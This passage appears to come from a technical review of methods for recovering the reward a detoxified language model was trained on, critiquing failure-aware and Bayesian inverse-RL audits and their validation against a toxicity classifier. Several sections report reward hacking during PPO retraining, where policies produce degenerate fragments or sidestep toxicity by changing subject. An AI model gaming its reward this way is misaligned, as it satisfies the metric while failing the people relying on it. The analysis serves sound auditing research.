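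### Learning from failures

Most training pairs soon have little effect on the learned reward. Once it scores an obscene insult far below a polite sentence, another such pair hardly changes it. Patel and colleagues argue that the informative pairs are those the reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures.

1. Fit a reward to all the pairs.
2. Pick out the failures.
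3. Train a second component of the reward on the failures under stricter terms, such as a larger required margin or a heavier weight in the loss.
4. Repeat, gradually reducing the emphasis on failures.

The extra weight starts at 10 and decays exponentially. One variant uses ground-truth labels to identify failures. The other, which Patel and colleagues call self-supervised, uses only the gaps between the reward's scores. It runs for 100 rounds, and the share of pairs it treats as failures falls from 20% to zero.

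The idea resembles a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. It works well if difficult pairs have correct labels. But in these data, the text labelled better is always the one the detoxified model wrote, and in many pairs both texts are harmless. In the earlier example of a baseline with 20% toxic continuations, a reward that measured only toxicity would "fail" on 40% of all pairs without making any mistake about toxicity. Extra training on those pairs would teach the reward other differences between the two models, such as style or sentence length.

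Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their margin test may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error. They also varied the share of pairs in which the baseline's text was toxic and the detoxified model's was not. When such pairs were scarce, every method recovered the reward less faithfully, and failure-aware recovery did about as well as the plain methods or slightly worse. Failure-aware recovery improved fastest as the share of these pairs grew.

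### Results for Pythia-410M

Patel and colleagues detoxified four models: SmolLM2 with 135 million and 360 million parameters, Gemma 3 with 270 million, and Pythia with 410 million. They used PPO with a KL penalty, the s-nlp group's RoBERTa classifier as the reward, and prompts that Perspective scored above 0.3. They then collected 20,000 pairs for each model family from prompts that scored above 0.5. The recovered reward was a small two-layer network whose input was each text's embedding from a separate sentence-embedding model. To test on different material, they used 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic human-labelled comments from Jigsaw's data.

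The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC (the AUROC defined earlier) measure classification, and higher is better. STARC measures the distance from the training reward, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware maximum-margin, ground-truth labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
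| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, ground-truth labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware maximum-margin, self-supervised | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, self-supervised | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The self-supervised maximum-entropy variant has the best F1 and AUC, but its distance from the training reward is 16% larger than that of plain maximum-entropy recovery. According to the paper's text, the self-supervised variant has the lowest STARC error and reduces misalignment by up to 24% compared with the baselines, but the table contradicts both claims. A variant with ground-truth labels has the lowest distance, 0.628, which is only 11% below that of plain maximum-entropy recovery. The self-supervised maximum-margin variant does differ from its baseline by 24%, but its distance is larger.

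For both base methods, identifying failures with ground-truth labels brought the recovered reward closer to the original, while identifying them from the reward's own scores moved it further away. Many of the self-supervised failures may have been pairs of harmless texts, which would explain this result but can't be confirmed from the table. The result weakens the claim that the method improves fidelity without outside supervision, because only the supervised variants improved it.

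A rough conversion, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives correlations with the training reward of about 0.80 for 0.628, 0.75 for 0.709 and 0.66 for 0.822. *IR³* reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 for its recovered rewards, but it studied 7-billion-parameter chat models and used a much larger reward network.

Patel and colleagues also compared the four models by size. Accuracy and STARC both improved up to 360 million parameters and worsened slightly at 410 million, so the researchers do not claim a general trend. The 410-million-parameter model is the only Pythia model of the four, so the drop may have more to do with model family than with size.

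### Why a better classifier can be a worse reconstruction

AUC compares the recovered reward with labels, while STARC compares it with the classifier that supplied the training reward. The labels and the classifier disagree wherever the classifier makes mistakes. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but STARC also depends on their size. In the following invented example, the original reward wrongly penalises a harmless mention of a gay neighbour.

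| Text | Original reward | Recovered reward A | Recovered reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite remark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless mention of a gay neighbour | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insult | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Threat | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| AUC against human labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| STARC distance from the original | 0 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Reward A corrects the classifier's mistake, while Reward B keeps it but exaggerates the penalty for threats. Both classify better than the original classifier but differ greatly from it. A perfect reconstruction would have the lowest AUC of the three because it would reproduce the mistake.

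A is the better choice for a toxicity filter but the wrong one for an audit, because it does not show that training penalised harmless text about gay people, which an auditor should find. An auditor who has no access to the original reward and picks the recovery method with the best classification score will favour rewards like A.

Patel and colleagues' results may also reflect differences other than toxicity between the detoxified model and the baseline. According to their table's caption, the scores come from the test set of preference pairs, although the text also mentions the Jigsaw comments. If the task was to tell the two models' outputs apart, a reward that measured only toxicity could reach an AUC of 0.922 only if about 84% of the baseline's test outputs were toxic and none of the detoxified model's were. Otherwise, the reward must have reflected other differences between the models,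 which would raise its AUC but make it a poorer copy of the toxicity classifier.

Reporting rank correlation with the training reward, as *IR³* does, would help distinguish these explanations. Corrected errors and preferences about style change this correlation, but exaggerated penalties don't if they keep the texts in the same order.

The size of the scores matters in later training as well as in audits, so two rewards that classify pairs identically can train very different models. *PEBS* (2026), a method for rescaling a reward model's scores, notes that PPO and DPO both use the sizes of rewards and not just their order. The rescaling leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but in a PPO experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, while the rescaled reward did not.

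Accuracy in classifying Jigsaw comments is a particularly indirect guide to how well a reward model will work in training. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains, RLHF applies the reward only to text that the current policy writes, so accuracy on other text may be misleading. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

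A large STARC distance doesn't prove that a reward's errors will harm training either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how errors in a reward affect policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Training generally makes a text rarer if it scores below the policy's average reward, so an error in its exact score usually does little harm. Reward B's exaggerated penalty for threats is probably an error of this kind. Errors on texts that the model almost never writes also make little difference at first.

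Some errors in the reward even help training. A policy can get stuck on mediocre text that is much more common than the best text, and scoring the mediocre text too low pushes the policy away from it. Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but their experiments with language models are consistent with them. In those experiments, accuracy measures that account for the harm of each error usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. A recovered reward that is further from the original could therefore detoxify a model just as well, or better, without describing what the first model learned any more accurately.

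### Retraining and disagreements

Patel and colleagues ran the retraining test on SmolLM2-360M for 100 epochs. About 4% of continuations were toxic after training with the original reward, 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard recovered reward. This is the best evidence for the failure-aware method. The detailed STARC results are for a different model, Pythia-410M, so we can't tell how close the reward that produced the 6% was to the original.

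Larger scores alone could also explain the improvement. Suppose 20% of the baseline's continuations were toxic, and the reward gave one score to all toxic texts and a higher score to all harmless texts. Multiplying the standard reward by about 1.5 would then reduce the ideal policy's toxicity from 9% to 6%, with the same KL penalty and the same ranking of texts. Emphasising failures tends to widen the gaps between scores, so a fair comparison would put the rewards on the same scale or compare toxicity at equal KL divergence.

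The disagreement analysis counts the texts that only one of two rewards classified correctly. It compares the self-supervised maximum-entropy variant with plain maximum-entropy recovery.

| Classified correctly by | 1,000 training texts | 10,000 Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 804 | 7,245 |
| Failure-aware only | 109 | 1,001 |
| Standard only | 29 | 457 |
| Neither | 58 | 1,297 |

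On the Jigsaw comments, accuracy is 82.5% for the failure-aware reward and 77.0% for the standard one. Only the failure-aware reward is correct on 1,001 comments, and only the standard one on 457, a difference far too large to be sampling noise. However, this test set has 10,000 comments and the one in the description of the experiments has 2,000, so these figures may come from a different test than the others.

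The 10,000 comments may also be mostly toxic. The breakdown by type shows that Detoxify labeled at least 4,967 of them "obscene", which would be nearly all of the toxic half in a balanced set. If most are toxic, a reward can gain accuracy by flagging more text of every kind, including harmless text.

The failure-aware reward's clearest gains are on obscene comments, which account for 407 of its net gain of 544 and which a list of swearwords could also detect. On threats, the failure-aware reward alone was right 31 times and the standard reward alone 24 times, a difference that could easily be chance. This result gives little support to Patel and colleagues' suggestion that their method could help auditors find blind spots in rare categories such as threats.

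### Do failures narrow down the reward?

Patel and colleagues also offer a theorem that stricter terms for failures shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and so reduce non-identifiability. For maximum-margin recovery, the proof compares the set of rewards with a gap of at least M in all pairs to the set of rewards that also have a gap of at least M_fail, a larger number, in the failure pairs. The second set is contained in the first, so it can't be larger.

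This is true but has little bearing on ambiguity, because rewards in the first set can enter the second if their scores are scaled up. Suppose M is 0.8 and M_fail is 1.6. Doubling all the scores of any reward that meets the ordinary margin makes every gap at least 1.6, so the doubled reward meets the stricter terms and still ranks all texts exactly as before. The stricter terms therefore don't rule out any ranking that the ordinary margin allows. According to the paper's appendix, the margin is arbitrary and can be rescaled together with the weights.

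According to the theorem's corollary, measures of ambiguity such as the set's diameter or volume must also shrink. But if the set contains any reward, it also contains every enlarged copy of that reward, so its diameter is infinite both before and after. If no reward can satisfy all the pairs, both sets are empty. This is a realistic possibility, since even the failure-aware reward misclassified 87 of the 1,000 training texts in the disagreement analysis.

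For maximum-entropy recovery, the theorem applies to the set of rewards whose total loss is below a fixed threshold. Giving failures more weight raises the loss, which shrinks this set. Multiplying the whole loss by ten would also shrink it, without adding any information about which reward is right.

The other option in the theorem is to give failures a lower temperature, but the proof wrongly states that this always raises the loss. It does so only for pairs in the wrong order. For a pair in the right order with a gap of 0.5, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.47 to 0.31. If that were the only pair in the data and the threshold were 0.4, the smallest acceptable gap would fall from 0.71 to 0.35, so the set of acceptable rewards would grow.

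Work on classifiers helps show when extra weight on failures can change the result. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study linear models that can fit every training example. They prove that if training with the logistic loss continues long enough, the model's weights point in the same direction whether or not hard examples count for more. Only the size of the weights keeps growing. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) shows that changing the temperature for some examples does affect the final direction, because it changes how wide a margin those examples need. A lower temperature requires a narrower margin for failures than for other pairs, so it treats failures less strictly.

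Zhai and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to these experiments, because the two-layer network probably could not fit all 20,000 pairs. When the network can't fit every pair, giving failures extra weight can change the recovered reward by changing which pairs it gets wrong. This may be useful, but it only selects a different imperfect fit and doesn't show that fewer explanations remain.

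The results across random seeds also don't show that failure-aware recovery generally narrows the set of possible rewards. Patel and colleagues report less variation with failure-aware recovery and take this as a sign of a smaller set. In their table, three of the four failure-aware variants vary less in F1 than the corresponding plain method, but three of the four vary more in AUC, and all four vary more in STARC, by factors of 3.5 to 18.5.

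Limiting the size of the weights would repair the maximum-margin argument, because rewards could no longer meet a larger margin just by growing. A larger margin could then exclude some rankings, but it might exclude the correct one. If the detoxified model wrote a harmless sentence that the classifier scored slightly worse than the baseline's harmless sentence, the true training reward would rank the baseline's sentence higher, which is the opposite of what the margin requires. Any positive margin would then rule out the true reward, and a larger margin on that pair would push the remaining rewards further from it.

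## Bayesian recovery: a range of rewards instead of one

Maximum-margin and maximum-entropy recovery each return a single reward, even when many others fit the pairs equally well. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, instead returns a probability distribution over rewards. The probable rewards differ only where the data leave the reward undetermined, so an auditor can in principle see which parts of the recovered reward to trust.

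Bou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built a three-stage audit on this idea. They inferred a distribution over rewards from pairs of continuations, examined how uncertain that distribution was, and retrained the baseline model on the average reward.

### From pairs to a distribution

The reward for a continuation o is again a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(o). The features φ(o) are a frozen language model's activations, averaged over the text and put on a common scale, and θ holds the weights. Before seeing any data, Bou and colleagues assume

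θ ~ N(0, σ₀²I)

This is the prior. It gives every weight the same normal distribution around zero, so no feature starts out more important than another. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = σ(α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

where α is a fixed temperature and, as before, o⁺ comes from the detoxified model and o⁻ from the baseline. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the pairs D to give the posterior:

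p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

No formula gives this posterior exactly, so the researchers approximate it by variational inference. They choose a simpler distribution q, which gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent, and adjust it to maximise

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term favours weights that explain the pairs, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The trade-off resembles the one in RLHF between reward and KL penalty.

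The researchers do this in five rounds. They split the pairs into five equal parts and fit q to the first part for 3,000 optimisation steps. The fitted distribution becomes the prior for the second part, and so on. After each round they record the log-determinant of q's covariance matrix, which for independent weights is the sum of their log-variances. The log-determinant falls as the distribution narrows. Bou and colleagues call this narrowing posterior contraction and treat it as evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking.

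### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the comparison is close or because the auditor doesn't know which reward is right. Bou and colleagues separate these with a standard formula:

total uncertainty = aleatoric + epistemic

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction across all probable rewards. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual rewards' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, and it is zero when all the rewards give the same prediction.

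The earlier example, in which insults always appeared with the name of a minority group, shows the difference. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to a reward that penalises only insults and one that penalises only group names. The percentages below are invented probabilities that the first text in the pair is preferred.

| Pair | Penalise insults | Penalise group names | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
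|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite sentence, insult naming a group | 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Two polite sentences naming no group | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Polite sentence naming no group, polite sentence naming one | 50% | 99% | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |

High epistemic uncertainty, as in the last row, is supposed to show an auditor where the data lack examples that would tell the two rewards apart.

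### How well the recovered reward ranks text

The main results are for two Llama models. Cohen's d is the gap between the average rewards of harmless and toxic texts, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| Toxicity, AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Toxicity, Cohen's d | 1.325 | 1.821 |
| Helpfulness, pairwise accuracy | 0.725 | 0.729 |

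Bou and colleagues describe the separation between toxic and harmless texts as sharp, which seems overstated for the smaller model. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would misclassify about 25% of a balanced set at a gap of 1.325, and about 18% at 1.821.

The larger model did better on toxicity, but this may be mostly because of its richer features rather than a clearer objective. Each reward is computed from its own model's features, and the 8B model's features describe every text in more detail. On helpfulness, where the original reward came from a reward model built on GPT-2, the larger model improved pairwise accuracy by only 0.004.

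The pairwise accuracy on toxicity, 0.752, is higher than a simple toxicity detector could reach. If the baseline was toxic 26% of the time, the highest rate among the six small models, and the detoxified model never was, a perfect detector would order those 26% of pairs correctly and half of the rest by chance, for an accuracy of 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63. It would reach 0.752 only if the baseline was toxic about half the time. At the 26% rate, the recovered reward must have scored the detoxified model's text higher in about two-thirds of the pairs that contained no toxic text.

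One possible explanation is that the reward reflects finer grades of toxicity. PPO trained the model on a continuous score, so it may have made mildly rude text rarer as well. The reward may also reflect other effects of training, such as a change in length or style. These explanations are inferences, and they assume that the test pairs came from prompts about as risky as those behind the 26%. If the prompts were milder, the gap would be larger. Scoring the same pairs with the original classifier would help distinguish between the explanations. If it graded the detoxified text as less toxic in 75% of pairs, finer grades of toxicity could account for the whole excess.

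Some of the calibration results are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. When a model orders a pair wrongly, it gives the true outcome a probability below 0.5, so the squared difference for that pair is at least 0.25. If 24.8% of pairs are in the wrong order, the Brier score must be at least 0.062, but Bou and colleagues report values as low as 0.053. They may have rescaled the probabilities first, a step they describe for some of their calibration tests. The detoxified model's text is always the correct answer in these pairs, so rescaling could improve the score by pushing every probability towards 1.

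They also report that the median entropy of the pairwise predictions fell from about 0.2 in the first round to nearly zero by the third, which means at least half the predictions were then almost certain. With an overall accuracy near 75%, the predictions can be well calibrated only if nearly all of the almost certain ones were right and the rest were little better than chance. It seems at least as likely that the predictions were overconfident.

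### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues compared single-round inference with the five-round procedure on Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy was similar, but the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five. They present this as evidence that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable.

Exact Bayesian updating could not produce such a gap from the same data. Updating the prior in five rounds, each with one fifth of the pairs, gives the same result as using all the pairs at once. Either the single round used fewer pairs or the approximation behaved differently in the two runs. The paper doesn't specify how many pairs the single round used.

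The two log-determinants are close to what we would expect if the single round used one fifth of the pairs. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the vector length of Llama-3.2-1B as 2,048, so a reward with one weight per feature has 2,048 weights. Dividing each log-determinant by 2,048 and taking the exponential gives a typical variance of 0.91 after the single round and 0.65 after five. Bou and colleagues don't state the prior variance, but if it was 1, a common choice, the single round raised a typical weight's precision (the inverse of its variance) from 1 to 1.10. Five gains of that size would raise it to 1.50, for a log-determinant of about −830, which is most of the way to the five-round value of −897.

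Optimisation may also have contributed. Five rounds of 3,000 steps total 15,000, and a single round of 3,000 may have stopped before the variances settled. Under either explanation, the sequential procedure itself would not be the cause.

The absolute narrowing is also modest. With a prior variance of 1, a typical weight in the 1B model's reward kept 65% of its original variance, so its standard deviation was still about four-fifths of what it was before the auditor saw any pairs. A typical weight in the 8B model's reward kept about 73%. The 8B model's log-determinant fell further in total, but only because its reward has 4,096 weights, twice as many as the 1B model's. Its posterior is wider per weight, although its reward classified text better. These figures are averages, and some weights may have narrowed far more than others. A different prior variance would change both percentages, but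 the typical variance after five rounds would still be 71% of that after the single round.

More seriously, the posterior would have narrowed whatever the data contained. At the best fit, the variance sᵢ² of each weight satisfies

1/sᵢ² = 1/(variance before the round) + Σ α² (Δφᵢ)² E_q[P(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over the pairs, Δφᵢ is the difference between the two texts in feature i, and P is the predicted probability that the first text is preferred. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so precision can only rise and the log-determinant can only fall. It would fall even if someone had decided by tossing a coin which text in each pair to call the detoxified one. Bou and colleagues write that an expanding posterior would flag conflicting pairs, but a round that has finished optimising can't produce one. The steady decline over five rounds is therefore a property of the method, and their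 better evidence is that AUROC and pairwise accuracy rose over the same rounds.

Treating the weights as independent also hides the kind of ambiguity the audit is meant to reveal. The penalties for insults and for group names are again an example. Suppose each has a prior variance of 1, and the pairs determine their sum to within about 0.1 but contain no information about how it divides between them. Treating the exact posterior as normal then gives these standard deviations.

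| Quantity | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two penalties | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Penalty for naming a group | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The penalty for naming a group is highly uncertain under the exact posterior. The approximation makes it look well determined, because the best-fitting distribution with independent weights has to be narrow in every direction to stay inside a posterior that is narrow in one. The approximation would therefore give far too low an epistemic uncertainty for a harmless sentence about a gay neighbour. Features from a language model are probably correlated to some degree, so the audit's figures may understate the remaining ambiguity. A version that keeps the correlations looks feasible, since a covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has only about 2.1 million distinct entries.

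A narrow posterior can also be centred on the wrong reward. Its width measures the remaining uncertainty, assuming that the reward is linear in the chosen features and that the pairs reflect preferences. If the detoxified model writes shorter texts than the baseline, more pairs will narrow the posterior around a reward for brevity, whether or not training rewarded brevity.

### The marker test

To test whether the uncertainty is useful, Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and collected the continuations. They then tried to identify which texts came from those prompts. Using the variance of a text's reward under the posterior, they reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 using toxicity scores. Reward variance was therefore sensitive to something unusual in these texts that toxicity scores mostly did not reflect.

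The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between reward variance and Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a text lies from the training data that takes the spread of the features into account. They interpret this as the model being aware of its own uncertainty. But much of the correlation follows from the algebra. With independent weights, the variance of a text's reward is

Σ sᵢ² φᵢ(o)²

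The features are standardised, so a typical training text scores near zero on each one. If the variances sᵢ² are all about the same, this sum is the squared distance from the centre of the training data, multiplied by a constant. The variances are exactly equal under the prior, so an auditor who had seen no pairs could compute the same distance and might do about as well on the marker test.

Reward variance is still a reasonable way to flag unfamiliar text, but it can miss shortcuts, because the ones that matter most are common in the training pairs. If the detoxified model's continuations consistently left out minority groups, the posterior could concentrate on rewards that penalize mentioning them, and a harmless mention would get a low score with low variance. Bou and colleagues expect a reward that has learned a shortcut to be overconfident, which looks the same from the outside as justified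 confidence.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues ran PPO on the baseline model separately for each round, with that round's average posterior weights as the reward. They repeated the runs five times.

The first-round reward led to reward hacking. Besides the "Edit. And" example, the trained model continued a sarcastic prompt about women getting back at men with "Mcument?)". Training was unstable, and final toxicity was higher than with later rewards. In the paper's strongest result, toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as far with the rewards from rounds two to five as with the original classifier, and the curves for reward and KL divergence stayed close to the original ones.

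This doesn't show that a narrower posterior prevented the hacking. PPO used only the average weights, so the width of the distribution had no direct effect on training. The average itself changed between rounds, and by the fifth it was based on five times as many pairs. A single reward fitted to the same pairs might have improved just as much. Maximum-entropy recovery with a penalty on large weights would be the natural comparison, since it starts from nearly the same assumptions and returns one reward. If it also stopped producing fragments once it had enough data, the improvement would be due to more data, not the Bayesian treatment.

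The printed samples from later rounds are fluent, but they cover only two prompts, and some are odd in ways that a toxicity score would miss. At one checkpoint trained on the fifth-round reward, the model followed the angry complaint that had led to "Edit. And" with praise for a "great book". With the second-round reward, it followed the sarcastic prompt with text about a charity that helps girls in India find jobs. With the third-round reward, it continued the same prompt by complaining, without swearing, that an unspecified "they" controlled the media and had created a false narrative. Bou and colleagues judge these outputs free of reward hacking. The outputs are much better than fragments, but changing the subject to something pleasant is another way to avoid toxicity, and readers would need many more samples to find out how common it is.

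### Putting the uncertainty into the reward

Most other work on Bayesian reward models aims to train better models, not to audit existing ones, and some of it uses the uncertainty where Bou and colleagues leave it out. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, first train an ordinary reward model on preferences. They then place a normal distribution around its fitted weights, with a covariance that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. Each response o gets an average reward r(o) and a variance Λ(o), and the score to maximise is

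r(o) − k√Λ(o) or r(o) − kΛ(o)

The constant k determines how heavily the score penalizes variance. A response unlike the training data has a large variance, so it scores lower even if its average reward is high.

They tested the penalty on best-of-n sampling, with a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on the labels of a 7-billion-parameter one. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without the penalty, the larger reward model's score eventually fell as the number of samples grew, the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. The penalty reduced this considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining averaging with the penalty worked better still.

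An example from their over-optimised RLHF run closely resembles the first-round failures in the audit. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the policy drifted into repeating "ensure" and "quality". The small reward model scored this answer 7.1, and the large one scored it −0.9.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is mathematically closer to the work of Bou and colleagues, since it also uses variational inference. But its model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at every token, and learns a policy at the same time. It learns from human preferences rather than trying to recover the objective of a trained model.

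With a small GPT-2, Cai and colleagues' method predicted which response people preferred in Anthropic's harmlessness data 70.3% of the time, against 70.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. With BART, another small model, the figures were 72.3% and 69.0%. The advantage almost disappeared after PPO on the harmlessness task, where their policy won 9.2% of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry policy, lost 9.1% and tied 81.7%. Like Bou and colleagues, they train the policy on the expected reward, so the predicted spread doesn't make training more cautious.

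Three papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes the main advantage of Bayesian reward models as the ability to use their uncertainty directly as a penalty during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* presents a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations, so users can redirect it without retraining. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors and aim to suppress accidental preferences for length or style. This is particularly relevant to pairs of responses taken from two models, because the responses may differ in both length and style.

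A penalty like the one Yang, Robeyns and colleagues use would be easy to add to the audit's third stage, because the posterior already gives a variance for every text. The first-round reward would be the best place to try it. "Edit. And" is probably far from the continuations in the training pairs, so it should have a high variance and lose much of its reward. But politely worded contempt resembles ordinary text, so its variance would be low and it would keep most of its reward.

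## Testing whether a recovered reward tracks toxicity or the classifier's errors

In most of these experiments, the training reward comes from a toxicity classifier, so even a perfect recovery method would reproduce the classifier's errors. If the classifier gave politely worded contempt a high reward, for example, the recovered reward would too. Recovery can show what a model was trained towards, but human judgment is needed to determine whether that reward tracks toxicity.

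### How an audit can go in a circle

Bou and colleagues validated the rewards they inferred with the same toxicity classifier that had supplied the training reward. Every figure in such an audit could be perfect even if the model still produced toxic text that the classifier misses. For example, if the classifier scores polite contempt as harmless, PPO leaves it in the model's output and the recovered reward also scores it as harmless. Comparing the recovered reward with the classifier would not reveal this error. The retraining test would also miss it if the same classifier counts the toxic continuations, because the contempt would go uncounted in both models.

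The comparison with the classifier is still a useful test of whether the method recovered the training reward, but it can't show that the model learned to avoid what people find toxic. Bou and colleagues list their use of a classifier in place of ground truth as a limitation of the study.

Even with a separate figure for how often the classifier agrees with people, we can't tell exactly how often the recovered reward does. Suppose all labels are yes or no, the recovered reward agrees with the classifier on 95% of texts, and the classifier agrees with people on 95%. The recovered reward could then agree with people on anything from 90% to 100% of texts. The figure is 100% if the recovered reward differs from the classifier on exactly the texts the classifier gets wrong, and 90% if it repeats all the classifier's mistakes and adds as many of its own.

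### Fifty texts in a thousand

Take 1,000 texts, and suppose that people and the classifier agree on 950 of them. The table compares three possible recovered rewards.

| Recovered reward | Agrees with people, all texts | Agrees with classifier, all texts | Agrees with classifier, the 50 disputed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the classifier | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Matches people | 100% | 95% | 0% |
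| Makes unrelated errors on 5% of texts | 95% | 90.5% | 5% |

A reward that copies the classifier agrees with people on 95% of the texts, and so does a reward that makes just as many errors unrelated to the classifier's. Only the 50 texts on which the classifier and people disagree can show which of the two a reward follows, because they give the same answer on the other 950.

Those 50 texts should include harmless texts that the classifier flags and toxic texts that it misses. If they were all false alarms, a reward that flagged everything would match the classifier on all of them. Researchers can also pair each false alarm with each missed toxic text, so that they don't have to choose a cut-off. In every such pair, the classifier gives the harmless text the lower reward, while people would give it the higher one. A copy of the classifier would therefore order all the pairs as the classifier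 does, a reward that matches people would order none of them that way, and random scores would do so about half the time.

Fifty disputed texts give only a rough estimate of how often a reward agrees with the classifier. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of that size could easily give a figure anywhere between 36% and 64%. With 400 texts, the range would shrink to about 45% to 55%. But if only one text in twenty is disputed, finding 400 means labelling about 8,000 ordinary texts, so it makes sense to search where classifiers are known to fail.

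Mistakes by human raters also matter much more in this small set than in the full one. If raters mislabel 2% of the 1,000 texts, they create about 20 apparent disagreements with the classifier, which was right in nearly all of them. Up to 40% of the 50 disputed texts could then be rating errors. Each text therefore needs several raters, and texts they disagree on are better analysed separately.

### Where to find disputed texts

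Earlier studies of classifier bias suggest four kinds of text to collect. Some material already exists for each.

| Kind of text | Typical classifier error | Existing material |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mention of a minority | False alarm | HateCheck; Jigsaw's 2019 competition data |
| Slur that the speaker reclaims, or quotes to condemn it | False alarm | HateCheck |
| Harmless text in African American English | False alarm | Tweets paired with white-aligned versions |
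| Contempt in polite language | Miss | ToxiGen |

HateCheck is the closest fit because it includes both hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. But its sentences are short and mostly built from templates, so they are not much like a language model's continuations. The paired tweets would need new toxicity ratings, preferably from people who know the dialect.

These categories only suggest candidates for the test set. A text belongs in the set if people broadly agree on whether it is toxic and the classifier used in training gets it wrong. A harmless sentence about a gay neighbour that the classifier scores correctly is still useful as a control. If the recovered reward penalises it, the recovery method introduced that error.

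Joselowitz and colleagues did not test a recovered reward on a set built this way, nor did Patel and colleagues, Bou and colleagues, or *IR³*. Bou and colleagues used their marker test to look for unusual text, but the texts that expose a classifier's errors may be ordinary.

If a recovered reward matches human judgments on the disputed texts, the model may never have learned the classifier's mistake, perhaps because it seldom wrote such texts during training. Or it may have learned the mistake and the recovery method missed it. Anyone with both models' weights can tell these cases apart by comparing the log ratios of the disputed texts with those of similar undisputed ones.

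### The closest existing test

In an appendix, Joselowitz and colleagues compare recovered rewards with both human labels and the training classifier on 500 Jigsaw comments. On 73 of the comments (14.6%), the reward recovered for the 410M model was right and the classifier was wrong. The published rates imply that the classifier made about 83 errors, so the recovered reward repeated only about 10 of them. If their errors were unrelated, two detectors with these error rates would share about five.

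But this reward's training examples may well have come from Jigsaw's human labels, so the result is weak evidence of what a reward inferred only from a model's behaviour would copy.

The smaller model's reward repeated roughly half of the classifier's errors, about as many as chance alone would produce. The classifier's errors were mostly missed toxic comments, and this reward missed half of all toxic comments. The overlap therefore isn't evidence that the reward copied the classifier. A count of repeated errors needs to be compared with the number expected if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated.

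The appendix also shows that overall agreement with a classifier can mean little. The failed 70M run's reward labeled every comment harmless, yet it agreed with the classifier on 64.2% of them because the classifier flagged only about a third. The most accurate recovered reward was not far above that, at 72%.

### Classifiers and test comments from the same source

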